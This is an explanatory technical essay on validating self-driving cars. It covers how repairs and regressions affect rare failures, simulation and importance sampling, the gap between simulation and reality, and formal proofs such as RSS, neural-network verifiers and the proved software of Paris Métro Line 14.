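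Koopman has conjectured that behaviour learned end to end is hard to correct. A single network has no separate rule about school buses for engineers to edit. They have to change the training data or the reward and retrain, which shifts parameters that the network also uses in other situations. This mechanism is plausible, but Waymo's recalls are poor evidence for it. Waymo has argued against relying on a single end-to-end system, and its reports describe a yielding feature and a prediction method that its engineers could examine separately. The failures still recurred, and these cases can't show whether a fully end-to-end system would be even harder to repair.

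### What failed repairs do to the long tail

The formula for surprises can allow for repairs that don't always work. Let q be the probability that a repair succeeds. Kind i still turns up at a rate of λᵢ per mile, but a successful repair now follows only a share q of those encounters. The average remaining rate after T miles becomes

R(T) = Σ λᵢ · exp(−qλᵢT)

This is the same curve as before, with qT in place of T. If half of all repairs work, the fleet needs twice as many miles to reach the same level of safety. That increase is modest compared with the effect of a heavy tail, which can multiply the required miles by thousands.

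Regressions do more damage, because they add new kinds of failure. Suppose, as before, that twenty new kinds of hazard appear in the fleet's cities each year, and that each repair also introduces one new fault with probability r. In the long run, the number of surprises per year, S, must satisfy

qS = 20 + rS

since the engineers have to remove kinds of failure as fast as the streets and their own updates add them. The solution is S = 20/(q − r). With perfect repairs, S is 20. If half the repairs work and one in ten introduces a new fault, S is 50. If r reaches q, the fleet never settles down, because each round of repairs adds at least as many failures as it removes.

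We cannot estimate q or r from Waymo's recalls, because they include only failures serious enough to report, and a repair that works the first time leads to no second recall. But we can fairly conclude that q is below 1 and r is above 0, even at the company with the most driverless experience and for something as common as a school bus.

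## Can simulation supply the missing scenarios?

When Waymo borrowed school buses in Austin, its engineers had two cars and four hours. In a simulator, the same software could approach a stopped bus a million times with no real child nearby, and the light pattern, the wait or the traffic could change each time. Developers can use these runs to train or test the software. How useful the runs are depends on where the simulated buses, streets and drivers come from.

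### Replaying recorded drives

The simplest method is to play back a recorded drive and see what the software would have done. Every scenario happened, but someone has to find the useful ones among millions of uneventful miles. A common filter is time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. Xu and colleagues point out that this time is hard to measure for something shapeless, such as a flock of birds. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to rank clips by risk. Given one hazardous and one harmless clip from a test collection, it would rank the hazardous one higher about 79 per cent of the time, so many hazards would still be far down the list.

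The main weakness of replay is that the other road users cannot react. If the software brakes harder than the human driver did, the recorded car behind drives into the software's car, although a real driver would have slowed down. If the software edges out into a junction, the recorded traffic carries on as if the car were not there. *HelloWorld* (2026), a paper on generated driving video, points out that a log cannot show how the scene would have developed if the car had taken another path.

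### Traffic that reacts

Closed-loop simulation recalculates the scene many times a second. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. A traffic simulator moves the other road users, and a physics simulator works out what the car's sensors would detect. The driving software responds with steering and braking commands, the physics simulator moves the car, and the traffic reacts to its new position.

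Simulation can supply the examples of recovery from small errors that recordings of careful drivers lack. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that, for simple lane-keeping, it was enough to shift camera images sideways and label them with the steering needed to correct the shift.

The scenarios in a closed-loop simulator come from maps and a model of how people drive. Older models follow simple rules, such as keeping a safe gap, so the simulated drivers rarely make human mistakes, and a car tested among them looks safer than it is. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic produce more natural driving, but Sun and colleagues say most cover only a short period, such as eight seconds, or a particular region.

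Dangerous behaviour is also hard to model because it is rare. Liu and Feng warn that a small absolute error in its probability could be fatal. A model that estimates the probability of each manoeuvre to within one in 100,000 could still put the probability of a one-in-a-million manoeuvre at zero, or at eleven times its true value.

### Rebuilding real scenes from video

A simulator can also start from a real street. Dash2Sim, the method Ghosh and colleagues used to collect their work-zone scenes, turns ordinary dashcam video into a three-dimensional scene. Video from a single moving camera does not show how large things are, because a model village filmed close up can look like a full-sized one. Dash2Sim therefore matches the video with Google Street View images whose positions are known. It then places the vehicles, cones and barrels in the scene and adds a road map from OpenStreetMap.

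Nobody measured these streets, so Ghosh and colleagues check each scene by replaying the original driver's path. The driver got through without an incident, so if the simulator reports that the car crashed or left the road, the reconstruction is probably wrong. Of the 4,244 scenes, 2,201 scored above 90 out of 100 and went into the test set. The check matters because a whole scene may sit 3 to 9 metres from its true place on the map, and a lane is about 3.5 metres wide.

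The team ran five planners, the software components that choose the car's path, through these scenes, which none of the planners had trained on. Each planner drove once among vehicles that followed their recorded paths and once among vehicles that reacted.

| Planner | Type | Score, recorded traffic | Score, reacting traffic | Collisions, recorded traffic | Collisions, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
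| PlanTF | learned | 17.7 | 18.0 | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | learned | 24.0 | 31.3 | 51.8% | 39.1% |
| Pluto | learned | 32.7 | 40.3 | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 53.0 | 53.7 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Pluto with safety rules | hybrid | 57.5 | 59.7 | 4.7% | 1.6% |

Even the best planner did poorly. Ghosh and colleagues say that all five failed to make the lane changes that temporary layouts required. Planners with hand-written rules coped better than purely learned ones. The type of simulation also matters. In the table, the hybrid planner had almost three times as many collisions when the other vehicles could not react.

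These planners received the exact positions of all the objects in the reconstructed scene, so the test did not measure whether a car's cameras would recognise a cone. Keeping only high-scoring scenes may also have removed some of the most disrupted roadworks, where a driver has good reason to leave the mapped lanes.

Engineers can also rebuild a scene's appearance to test cameras. 3D Gaussian splatting represents a street as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from a new viewpoint. Waymo (2026), announcing a rival method, says these images break down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, because the original cameras never captured the missing parts.

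### Worlds generated by a learned model

Waymo's alternative is a world model, a network that learns from video to predict what the sensors will detect next, given the recent past and the car's actions. Repeating the prediction produces a simulated drive. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and generates lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the road layout, the behaviour of other road users or the car's route. They can also describe a scene in words.

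Waymo says Genie can generate events that Waymo's fleet has never observed, including a tornado and an encounter with an elephant, because the model was trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo also says its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds. The announcement illustrates these claims with video clips, but it includes no measurement of how accurate the generated scenes are and no comparison of the software's behaviour in generated and real events.

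One of the clips, which Waymo published in February 2026, shows furniture floating in a flooded suburban street. In April, one of the company's cars identified deep water on a 40 mph road and kept going. The clip doesn't show that Waymo had tested its software on flooded roads, let alone fast ones. But a company that can generate a scenario still has to choose to simulate it, decide what the car should do and get the software to do it.

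Published tests of other world models give reason for caution. *WorldLens* (2025), a benchmark, scored driving world models on appearance, geometry, physical plausibility and usefulness for driving, and found that none did well on everything. Models that produced convincing surfaces often violated physics, while those with stable geometry fell short on realistic behaviour. The benchmark appeared before Waymo's announcement, so it doesn't show how Waymo's model would score.

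*From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) uses the term "dynamical hallucinations" for plausible video that breaks physical laws, such as a glass that shatters before it hits the floor. The equivalent in a driving test might be a lorry that stops in half its real braking distance. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) propose catching such errors by checking generated paths against the limits of vehicle dynamics, such as how abruptly a car's sideways acceleration can change.

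Errors also build up as a generated drive continues, so Sun and colleagues consider world models suitable only for short scenarios. Waymo says a more efficient version of its model stays realistic over longer scenes, but again gives no figures. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it is also an open question how much realistic images help a car to plan.

### Making rare events frequent without losing count

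A simulator that produces a thousand crashes shows developers what to repair, but it doesn't tell them how often those crashes would happen on the road. Ordinary simulation can estimate this, but slowly. Suppose one kind of crash has a probability p of one in a million per drive. In N simulated drives it happens about Np times, and this count typically varies by about √(Np), so the relative error is

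√(Np) / Np = 1/√(Np)

An error of 10 per cent requires Np to be 100, which means 100 million drives.

Importance sampling makes the crash more frequent and then corrects for having done so. Let P(x) be the probability of a particular drive x in real traffic, and q(x) its probability in the altered simulator. Each crash counts as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of drives. The estimate is right on average, because

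Σ q(x) · P(x)/q(x) = Σ P(x) = p

where both sums run over all drives that end in the crash.

If the altered simulator makes each of these drives ten thousand times more likely, one drive in a hundred ends in the crash, and each crash is counted as 10⁻⁴ of a crash to compensate. For n drives and a crash probability of Q = 0.01, the estimate's relative error is √((1 − Q)/(nQ)), which falls to 10 per cent at n = 9,900. Those drives would contain about 99 crashes, and the estimate would be 99 × 10⁻⁴ / 9,900, or one in a million. The unaltered simulator would take about ten thousand times as many drives to reach the same precision.

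The weights depend on P, the frequency in real traffic. If real drivers cut in three times as often as the developer's model of traffic assumes, every cut-in crash gets a third of the weight it should. Running more drives then makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

A poor choice of q can also make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose half of the crashes come from cars that cut in and half from drivers who run a red light. An engineer makes the cut-in crashes ten thousand times more likely, but accidentally makes the red-light crashes a hundred times less likely. In 9,900 drives, the simulator produces about 50 cut-in crashes and almost certainly no red-light crashes. The estimate is then about half the true value, yet its apparent error is only 14 per cent. If a red-light crash does occur, it counts as 100 crashes, and the estimate jumps to about ten thousand times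 the true value. If the simulator cannot produce red-light crashes at all, the estimate stays at about half the true value however many drives the engineer runs.

Long drives are also a problem, because a drive's weight is the product of the weights of every choice each driver makes. Eight cars that each choose a manoeuvre ten times a second make 3,200 choices in 40 seconds. If each choice has a weight that typically differs from 1 by 10 per cent, the average squared weight of the drive is 1.01³²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10¹³, and a few enormous weights dominate the estimate. If the simulator alters only ten of the choices, the average squared weight is about 1.1.

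*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes an alternative, subset simulation, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million crash might require the gap between two cars to shrink through six stages, with a one-in-ten chance of reaching each stage from the one before. In the ideal case, estimating the crash probability with an error of 10 per cent takes about 5,400 drives per stage, or 32,400 in total. The method needs a measure of approaching danger, so it helps less when the software fails to detect a pedestrian, because nothing may look wrong until the last moment.

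### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a method that alters only a few choices per drive. The method fills a simulated road with cars that normally behave like recorded drivers. At each moment, the program estimates whether the situation could lead to a crash within a short time, such as one second. If it could, a neural network sets the probability that a selected car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Otherwise, the traffic behaves naturally and the weight does not change.

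The network learns these probabilities by reinforcement learning. It receives a penalty for each crash, with a larger penalty for crashes that have a large weight, so it learns to make the crashes that matter most in real traffic more frequent. Training is "dense" because it discards the moments when no crash is near, to counter the curse of rarity. In one experiment, where the only goal was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. A network trained on all the steps made no progress.

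On a simulated two-lane motorway, the car under test crashed about once in every 6 million 400-metre drives in ordinary traffic, and once in every 310 in the trained traffic. Estimating the ordinary crash rate to within 30 per cent took 190 million drives in ordinary traffic and 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The gain would have been roughly ten times larger if every crash in the trained traffic had carried equal weight in the estimate, since about 30 equally weighted crashes are enough for that precision and 91,000 drives produce nearly 300.

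Feng and colleagues then drove a real car on two empty test tracks, where its software responded to virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million by ordinary testing. This comparison is the basis for the upper end of their claim that the method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

They also tried a variant that collected its training data with the same network it was training. This variant produced more and more crashes as training went on, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low, so simulating more crashes does not guarantee a better estimate.

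The benchmark for all these results was ordinary simulation rather than driving on real roads. Feng and colleagues consider the simulation representative because they built its traffic from recorded driving. They varied only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road, leaving out weather, roadworks and road signs.

The same Michigan group has since filled some of these gaps with TeraSim, a simulator that adds pedestrians, cyclists, weather and roadworks. Sun and colleagues ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, about 6,000 times in TeraSim and estimate that it would crash once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware's planner received the exact positions of all objects, so perception errors caused none of the simulated crashes. Sun and colleagues treat this result as validating TeraSim's ability to estimate crash rates, but they do not compare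 it with any data from Autoware driving on real roads.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulator whose developers adjusted the rate of simulated human errors until the frequency, types and locations of crashes matched five years of Michigan records. For testing, they then multiplied the probability of each predicted collision by 3,000.

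Importance sampling has passed a stricter test outside driving. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the frequency of more than 300 rare AI model outputs for which they had independent reference probabilities. In the settings easiest to verify, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. There are no such reference probabilities for the rarest driving crashes.

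### How well do simulated results match real ones?

The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what would happen in reality. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways it misleads. When a simulator is easier than reality, it hides failures that the real car would have, which gives engineers false confidence. Faults in the simulator itself cause false alarms, and engineers then spend time on problems that don't exist.

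A simulated car perceives its surroundings differently from a real one. Simulated lidar may miss the spray behind a lorry, and a simulator may give the software a complete view from above that no real car has. The simulated car also moves differently. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a paper on transferring a driving model from a simulator to a real vehicle, explains that the same command produces different motion in each because of differences in steering ratio, tyre grip and the delay before the brakes respond.

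Researchers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by running one object detector on matching real and simulated images, comparing the paths of a real and a simulated car, or checking whether both cars pass the same test. A simulation that matches reality on one of these measures may not match it on another. For example, a simulated street may look perfect while the simulated tyres grip too well, and small visual errors may not affect how the car drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as perception together with safety outcomes.

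The most encouraging comparisons between simulation and reality come from robot arms. *DREAM* (2026) tested three types of robot control software on two tasks, both in reality and in a simulated reconstruction. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, and the simulator ranked the three types correctly. In all but one case, however, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than the real one. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, using a learned world model as the simulator.

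A simulator that is off by ten percentage points can still be good enough for choosing the better of two robots, but it is useless for deciding whether a car crashes once in a million drives or once in ten million. The robot studies also compared frequent events, which researchers can count within a few hours.

For driving, the evidence is less favourable. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite experiments in which failures found in simulation only partly carried over to a physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. *Fail2Drive* (2026) makes good use of simulation by pairing each unfamiliar route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic, so any difference in performance comes from the unfamiliar element. Its developers do not claim that the results carry over directly to real roads.

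Simulators are hardest to validate directly for the worst crashes. To check a simulated rate of fatal crashes to within 10 per cent, a company would need data on about 100 real ones, which would take 9.7 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Waymo had driven nearly 200 million driverless miles by February 2026, and human drivers would have had about two fatal crashes over that distance. A developer can validate a simulator on minor collisions and near misses, but has to assume that it is also accurate for fatal crashes.

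*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that it is unsafe to assume a simulator covers the dangerous scenarios because it matches the overall statistics. It can still miss the combinations that kill people, such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility together. Developers usually report the total distance simulated, which does not show whether the simulation included any such combination.

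### Can a simulator reveal something nobody foresaw?

Sun and colleagues claim that TeraSim uncovers "unknown unsafe events". In their main example, a car cuts in front of the Autoware vehicle, which brakes to a stop. The other car leaves, Autoware pulls away very slowly, and a driver behind runs into it. Nobody had written this sequence in advance, and it exposed a real weakness in Autoware's behaviour. In an older experiment, *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a learning program controlled the simulated conditions and found that dense fog disabled the tested car's perception and made it stop mid-drive.

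Sceptics can reply that people had supplied every element of these scenarios. TeraSim's developers define each dangerous behaviour, the condition that triggers it and its probability. The 2020 program could find the problem with fog only because its simulator had a setting for fog. Before electric scooters appeared, no amount of searching in either simulator would have produced a person riding one at 15 miles an hour, because neither simulator would have included scooters.

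World models weaken this objection because they learn from vast collections of video instead of an engineer's list. Such a model may well contain objects and events that nobody on the development team has thought about. But engineers can only request scenarios they have already thought of, such as one with an elephant, and a model that runs without instructions will mostly generate ordinary traffic. The developer also needs a way to recognise when the car has behaved wrongly in a situation nobody has written a rule for.

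Published evidence indicates that simulators can reveal unforeseen combinations and sequences of known things. To test directly whether they can also reveal new kinds of thing, researchers could train a world model only on video from before electric scooters were common and see whether it ever generates a rider who moves like a real one. Even if it did, they could not use importance sampling to estimate how much scooters add to the crash rate, because the weights require the frequency of scooters in real traffic, which nobody would have recorded.

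## Can safety be proved instead of learned from examples?

A simulator can expose a failure only in a scenario it generates. Formal verification produces a proof that covers every input in a defined set, even if the set is infinite and nobody has seen most of its members.

Proof may therefore help with the long tail of rare situations. Suppose someone proves that a car with a certain gap in front of it can always stop in time. The theorem refers to positions, speeds and braking rates, not kinds of road user, so it would have applied to the first electric scooter as well as to any van. But the guarantee would still have depended on the car's software reporting the scooter's position and speed correctly.

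### A formula for following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules designed so that engineers can prove things about them. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it at Mobileye in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It states five common-sense rules mathematically: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

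For the first rule, they consider the worst case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind goes on accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its highest acceleration during that time, b is the lowest rate at which it then brakes, and B is the highest rate at which the front car brakes. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

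Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375 metres

or about two seconds of driving. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

Comparing stopping distances is enough because the front car brakes harder than the rear car. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. Induction extends the result to a whole journey. Before any collision, the gap must shrink to the safe minimum. At that moment the rear car starts to respond, and by the formula it can still stop in time. It keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks.

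The theorem is only as good as the values in it:

| What happens at 20 m/s | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Both cars behave as assumed | 40.4 m |
| The front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.4 m |
| The rear car manages only 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.8 m |
| The front car stops dead, for instance against a lorry | 65.4 m |

If the front car braked at 10 m/s², a rear car that had kept the 40.4-metre gap could hit it at about 6 m/s, or 14 mph. A cautious designer could assume that any car may stop dead, but this requires a larger gap. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps that gap, a lane carries about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that safety and traffic flow conflict here, and they want regulators to choose the values to assume.

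### What the RSS theorem leaves out

RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash, and that there would be no crashes if everybody followed the rules. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop one of them from driving into it. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on RSS, also makes its guarantees conditional on everybody following the rules, but robotaxis share the road with people who don't.

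A car can also satisfy the theorem and still drive badly. In the TeraSim experiments, Autoware pulled away so slowly that a driver behind ran into it. Under the first RSS rule, the driver behind would normally be responsible, but the collision could still injure a passenger's neck.

Another complaint, made in *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), was that RSS states its rules in equations of motion rather than formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences systematically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly addressed this. It describes RSS in the language of KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that cars do not collide along the direction of travel. The method then translates the model into Python code while preserving the proof, and uses monitors to check whether simulated cars move as the model assumes.

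### How a solver checks a neural network

RSS specifies how a car should respond to the objects around it. Neural networks usually have to detect those objects first, and in an end-to-end model they also plan the path, so researchers have tried to prove properties of the networks themselves.

Most of the arithmetic in a network is linear, meaning that it only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds. In many networks the exception is the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so each ReLU is either on or off. Once every ReLU's state is fixed, the whole network is a single linear function, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method can check whether any input breaks a given property.

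Suppose a tiny network has one input x between −1 and 1. One ReLU receives x, the other receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. There are infinitely many possible inputs, but we can prove that the sum never exceeds 1 by checking the four combinations of units being on or off. If only the first unit is on, the sum is x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, it is −x, which is also at most 1. The units can be both on or both off only when x is 0, and then the sum is 0.

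A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, described a solver that avoids checking most of them:

1. It looks for an input that breaks the property, and starts with trial values that may violate some of the network's equations.
2. It repairs the violations one at a time, which may cause new ones elsewhere.
3. If it has to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off.
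4. Along the way it narrows the range of each value. A unit whose input can't be negative is always on and needs no split.
5. If all the equations hold at once, the solver has found a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is proved.

In tests, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

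### Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance

The test case was ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, researchers replaced the table with 45 small networks that took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

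Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Reluplex covered every point in two defined sets of encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, and proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in either set. The proofs took about 11 hours in total. Reluplex ran out of time trying to prove another property. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

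One result shows how hard it is to write the right property. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver correctly found violations in 35 of the 36 networks it tested. But the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, and on reflection this behaviour was judged acceptable, so the property was stricter than necessary.

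### How far the tools have come

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares verification tools on the same networks, using hardware of equal cost. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

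That percentage needs some care. The entrants vote on which sets go into the main track, and almost a third of the problems came from one set of small sentence classifiers, all of which the winner solved. Without that set, its share is 91 per cent. The individual sets are more informative:

| Task | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
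| Labelling photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognising objects after a slight camera movement | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Recognising German traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Some of the ACAS Xu checks originally took days, but three tools now settle all 186 with a limit of under two minutes each. Size alone is no longer the barrier, since checks on the network with 138 million parameters produced only proofs, while checks on the much smaller traffic-sign networks produced none. The traffic-sign set contains nine images, each at five levels of disturbance, so it is weak evidence of how often such networks fail. Although the best of the three networks recognises 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, none of the nine images led to a proof, even at the smallest disturbance.

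For images, the property is usually robustness, meaning the answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly. The change can be very small, such as the camera shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre in the table. Training a network to be provably robust can also lower its accuracy. One network trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes was right 84 per cent of the time. When each colour value was allowed to change by up to 2 steps out of 255, a solver could prove that the right answer would stay the same for only 66 per cent of the photographs.

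The solvers are also software and make mistakes. One early-stage tool gave 955 wrong or unsupported answers, while the winner gave one. On a set of 200 image problems, a tool called ACT claimed 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 123. The set's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal faulty solvers, so the result doesn't settle whether ACT is better or wrong. Many solvers also calculate with exact numbers while the real network uses rounded ones, so a proof may not hold for the network in use. The organisers want each solver to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

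### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

A modern driving model is far harder to verify than the ACAS Xu networks. The Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method above, avoids the need to verify the model. A complex controller normally drives, engineers verify a simple controller as a backup, and a runtime monitor decides which of the two is in charge. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites two papers on this design.

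The monitor needs a set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller is guaranteed to keep the car safe. At each check, the monitor works out every state the car could reach before the next one. The complex controller stays in charge if all of them are recoverable; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The switch must happen while the car is still in a recoverable state, because the proof doesn't apply outside those states.

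RSS can supply this switching condition. In the earlier example, the simple controller would brake as soon as the gap fell below 40.4 metres. The half-second response time would have to cover both the time between checks and the delay in the brakes.

The proof does not depend on the complex controller, so engineers can retrain that controller without losing the guarantee. This would help a company like Waymo, whose August 2025 release made its cars drive past stopped school buses. A monitor could have enforced a rule against moving while the perception software reported an extended stop arm. The engineers would still have had to decide what the car should do when it was blocking an ambulance, but they could have put that decision in one place and checked it.

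However, the monitor sometimes makes the car brake when there is no danger. Suppose another driver moves into the lane 30 metres ahead, at the same speed of 20 m/s. The gap is below the required 40.4 metres, so the monitor must act, although the other driver probably doesn't intend to brake. If the car brakes at once at 4 m/s², it needs about half a second to restore a safe gap. The passengers feel a firm jolt, and the braking surprises anyone following closely.

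Needless braking can cancel out a monitor's safety benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor prevents one crash every million miles and brakes needlessly every 100 miles. If one in 10,000 of those needless brakings leads to a rear-end collision, the monitor causes as many crashes as it prevents. It may still be worth having if the crashes it prevents are much worse than the ones it causes. Engineers can also reduce needless braking by assuming that other drivers brake less hard, but then the proof covers fewer real emergencies.

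Recoverable states are hard to find when the motion is complicated. Developers can train a neural network to mark the boundary of these states, then use a solver to check the network. The 2026 competition included a set of these problems for control tasks with two to six variables. The winner proved six of the twelve networks correct and the other six incorrect, but a street has many more variables than these tasks.

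### What was proved for Line 14 of the Paris Métro

Driverless trains have carried millions of passengers on Line 14 of the Paris Métro since 1998. The developer, Matra Transport International, wrote the safety-critical control software with the B method, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification.

In this method, engineers first describe the system abstractly, together with properties that must always hold, such as that two trains never have permission to enter the same stretch of track. They prove that every operation preserves these properties. They then add detail in stages, proving that each version agrees with the one before, until a program can translate the last version into ordinary code.

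According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), the models for Line 14 had more than 110,000 lines. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, says that the models produced 86,000 lines of Ada code and required 27,800 small proofs. Software completed about 92 per cent of these automatically. People had to guide the other 2,250 or so, which took 7.1 person-months.

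The later record is good, though much of it comes from interested parties. CLEARSY, which sells the tool that checks B proofs, says in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) that the software still keeps the line safe. *B in Large-Scale Projects* reports that Siemens later used B for all its vital railway software and found it cheaper than conventional methods over the whole development process. Siemens paid for that process, so its continued use of B is better evidence than a vendor's praise.

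The railway proofs covered only the software functions relevant to safety, according to the mailing-list post. Even a correct program can fail on a faulty chip, so the designers ran the software on a special processor system that encodes data to expose hardware errors. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* likewise says that proved controllers for platform doors are guaranteed to behave correctly only as long as their components work.

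A proof also cannot show that engineers chose the right properties. Sabatier and Burdy (2013), in *Métro de New York CBTC Flushing*, describe a proof about the signalling of a New York subway line that derives the safety of the whole system from the assumed properties of each subsystem. They distinguish this from validation, the judgement that the engineers are building the right system.

Line 14 therefore shows that proof can work for a large, real transport system. But people wrote its specification in terms of trains, track sections, speeds and doors, and none of the proofs involved identifying whether pixels in an image showed a person.

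### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

To prove that a car always detects pedestrians, someone has to state what the solver should check. For ACAS Xu, "the other aircraft is directly ahead" is a range of angles, but for a camera, "there is a pedestrian ahead" would have to describe every possible image of a person, including people in wheelchairs, under umbrellas, behind parked cars and in carnival costumes. Nobody has written such a description. If someone could write it as a formula, engineers could use it as the detector and would hardly need the network.

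Robustness proofs use labelled examples in place of the missing definition. Engineers take a photograph that a person has labelled and prove that the system still gives that label when the image changes slightly. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved a property of this kind in 66 of 72 problems for a simplified object detector that used images 52 pixels wide. Each proof covers only images very similar to the chosen photograph. A hand-held stop sign differs from a fixed one by more than slight changes in colour, so proofs about photographs of fixed signs don't cover it. To cover the long tail this way, a developer would again need an example of everything in it.

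A definition that can generate pictures doesn't have to recognise them, which is a partial solution. One set of problems in the competition joins an image generator to a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator receives the aircraft's position and angle, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings, and draws what the camera would see. The solver can then work with four numbers instead of thousands of pixels. α,β-CROWN proved that the steering stayed within stated limits in 59 of the 60 problems and showed that it did not in the other.

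These are proofs about a system that steers by camera, but they apply only to images the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of a taxiway with a fuel spill, the proofs don't cover that scenario. The question of whether the training data contained every scenario now applies to the generator instead of the steering network.

### Settling for a probability

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues combine formal rules for driving decisions with a statistical guarantee for sensing, rather than a proof that perception is correct. They aim for fewer than one death per billion hours of driving, compared with about one per million hours for human drivers. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data can be enough to validate the sensing.

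Redundancy reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose cameras and radar each miss something critical about once in 32,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The developer doesn't have to observe a double failure, because 100,000 hours of testing are enough to see each sensor system fail about three times on its own.

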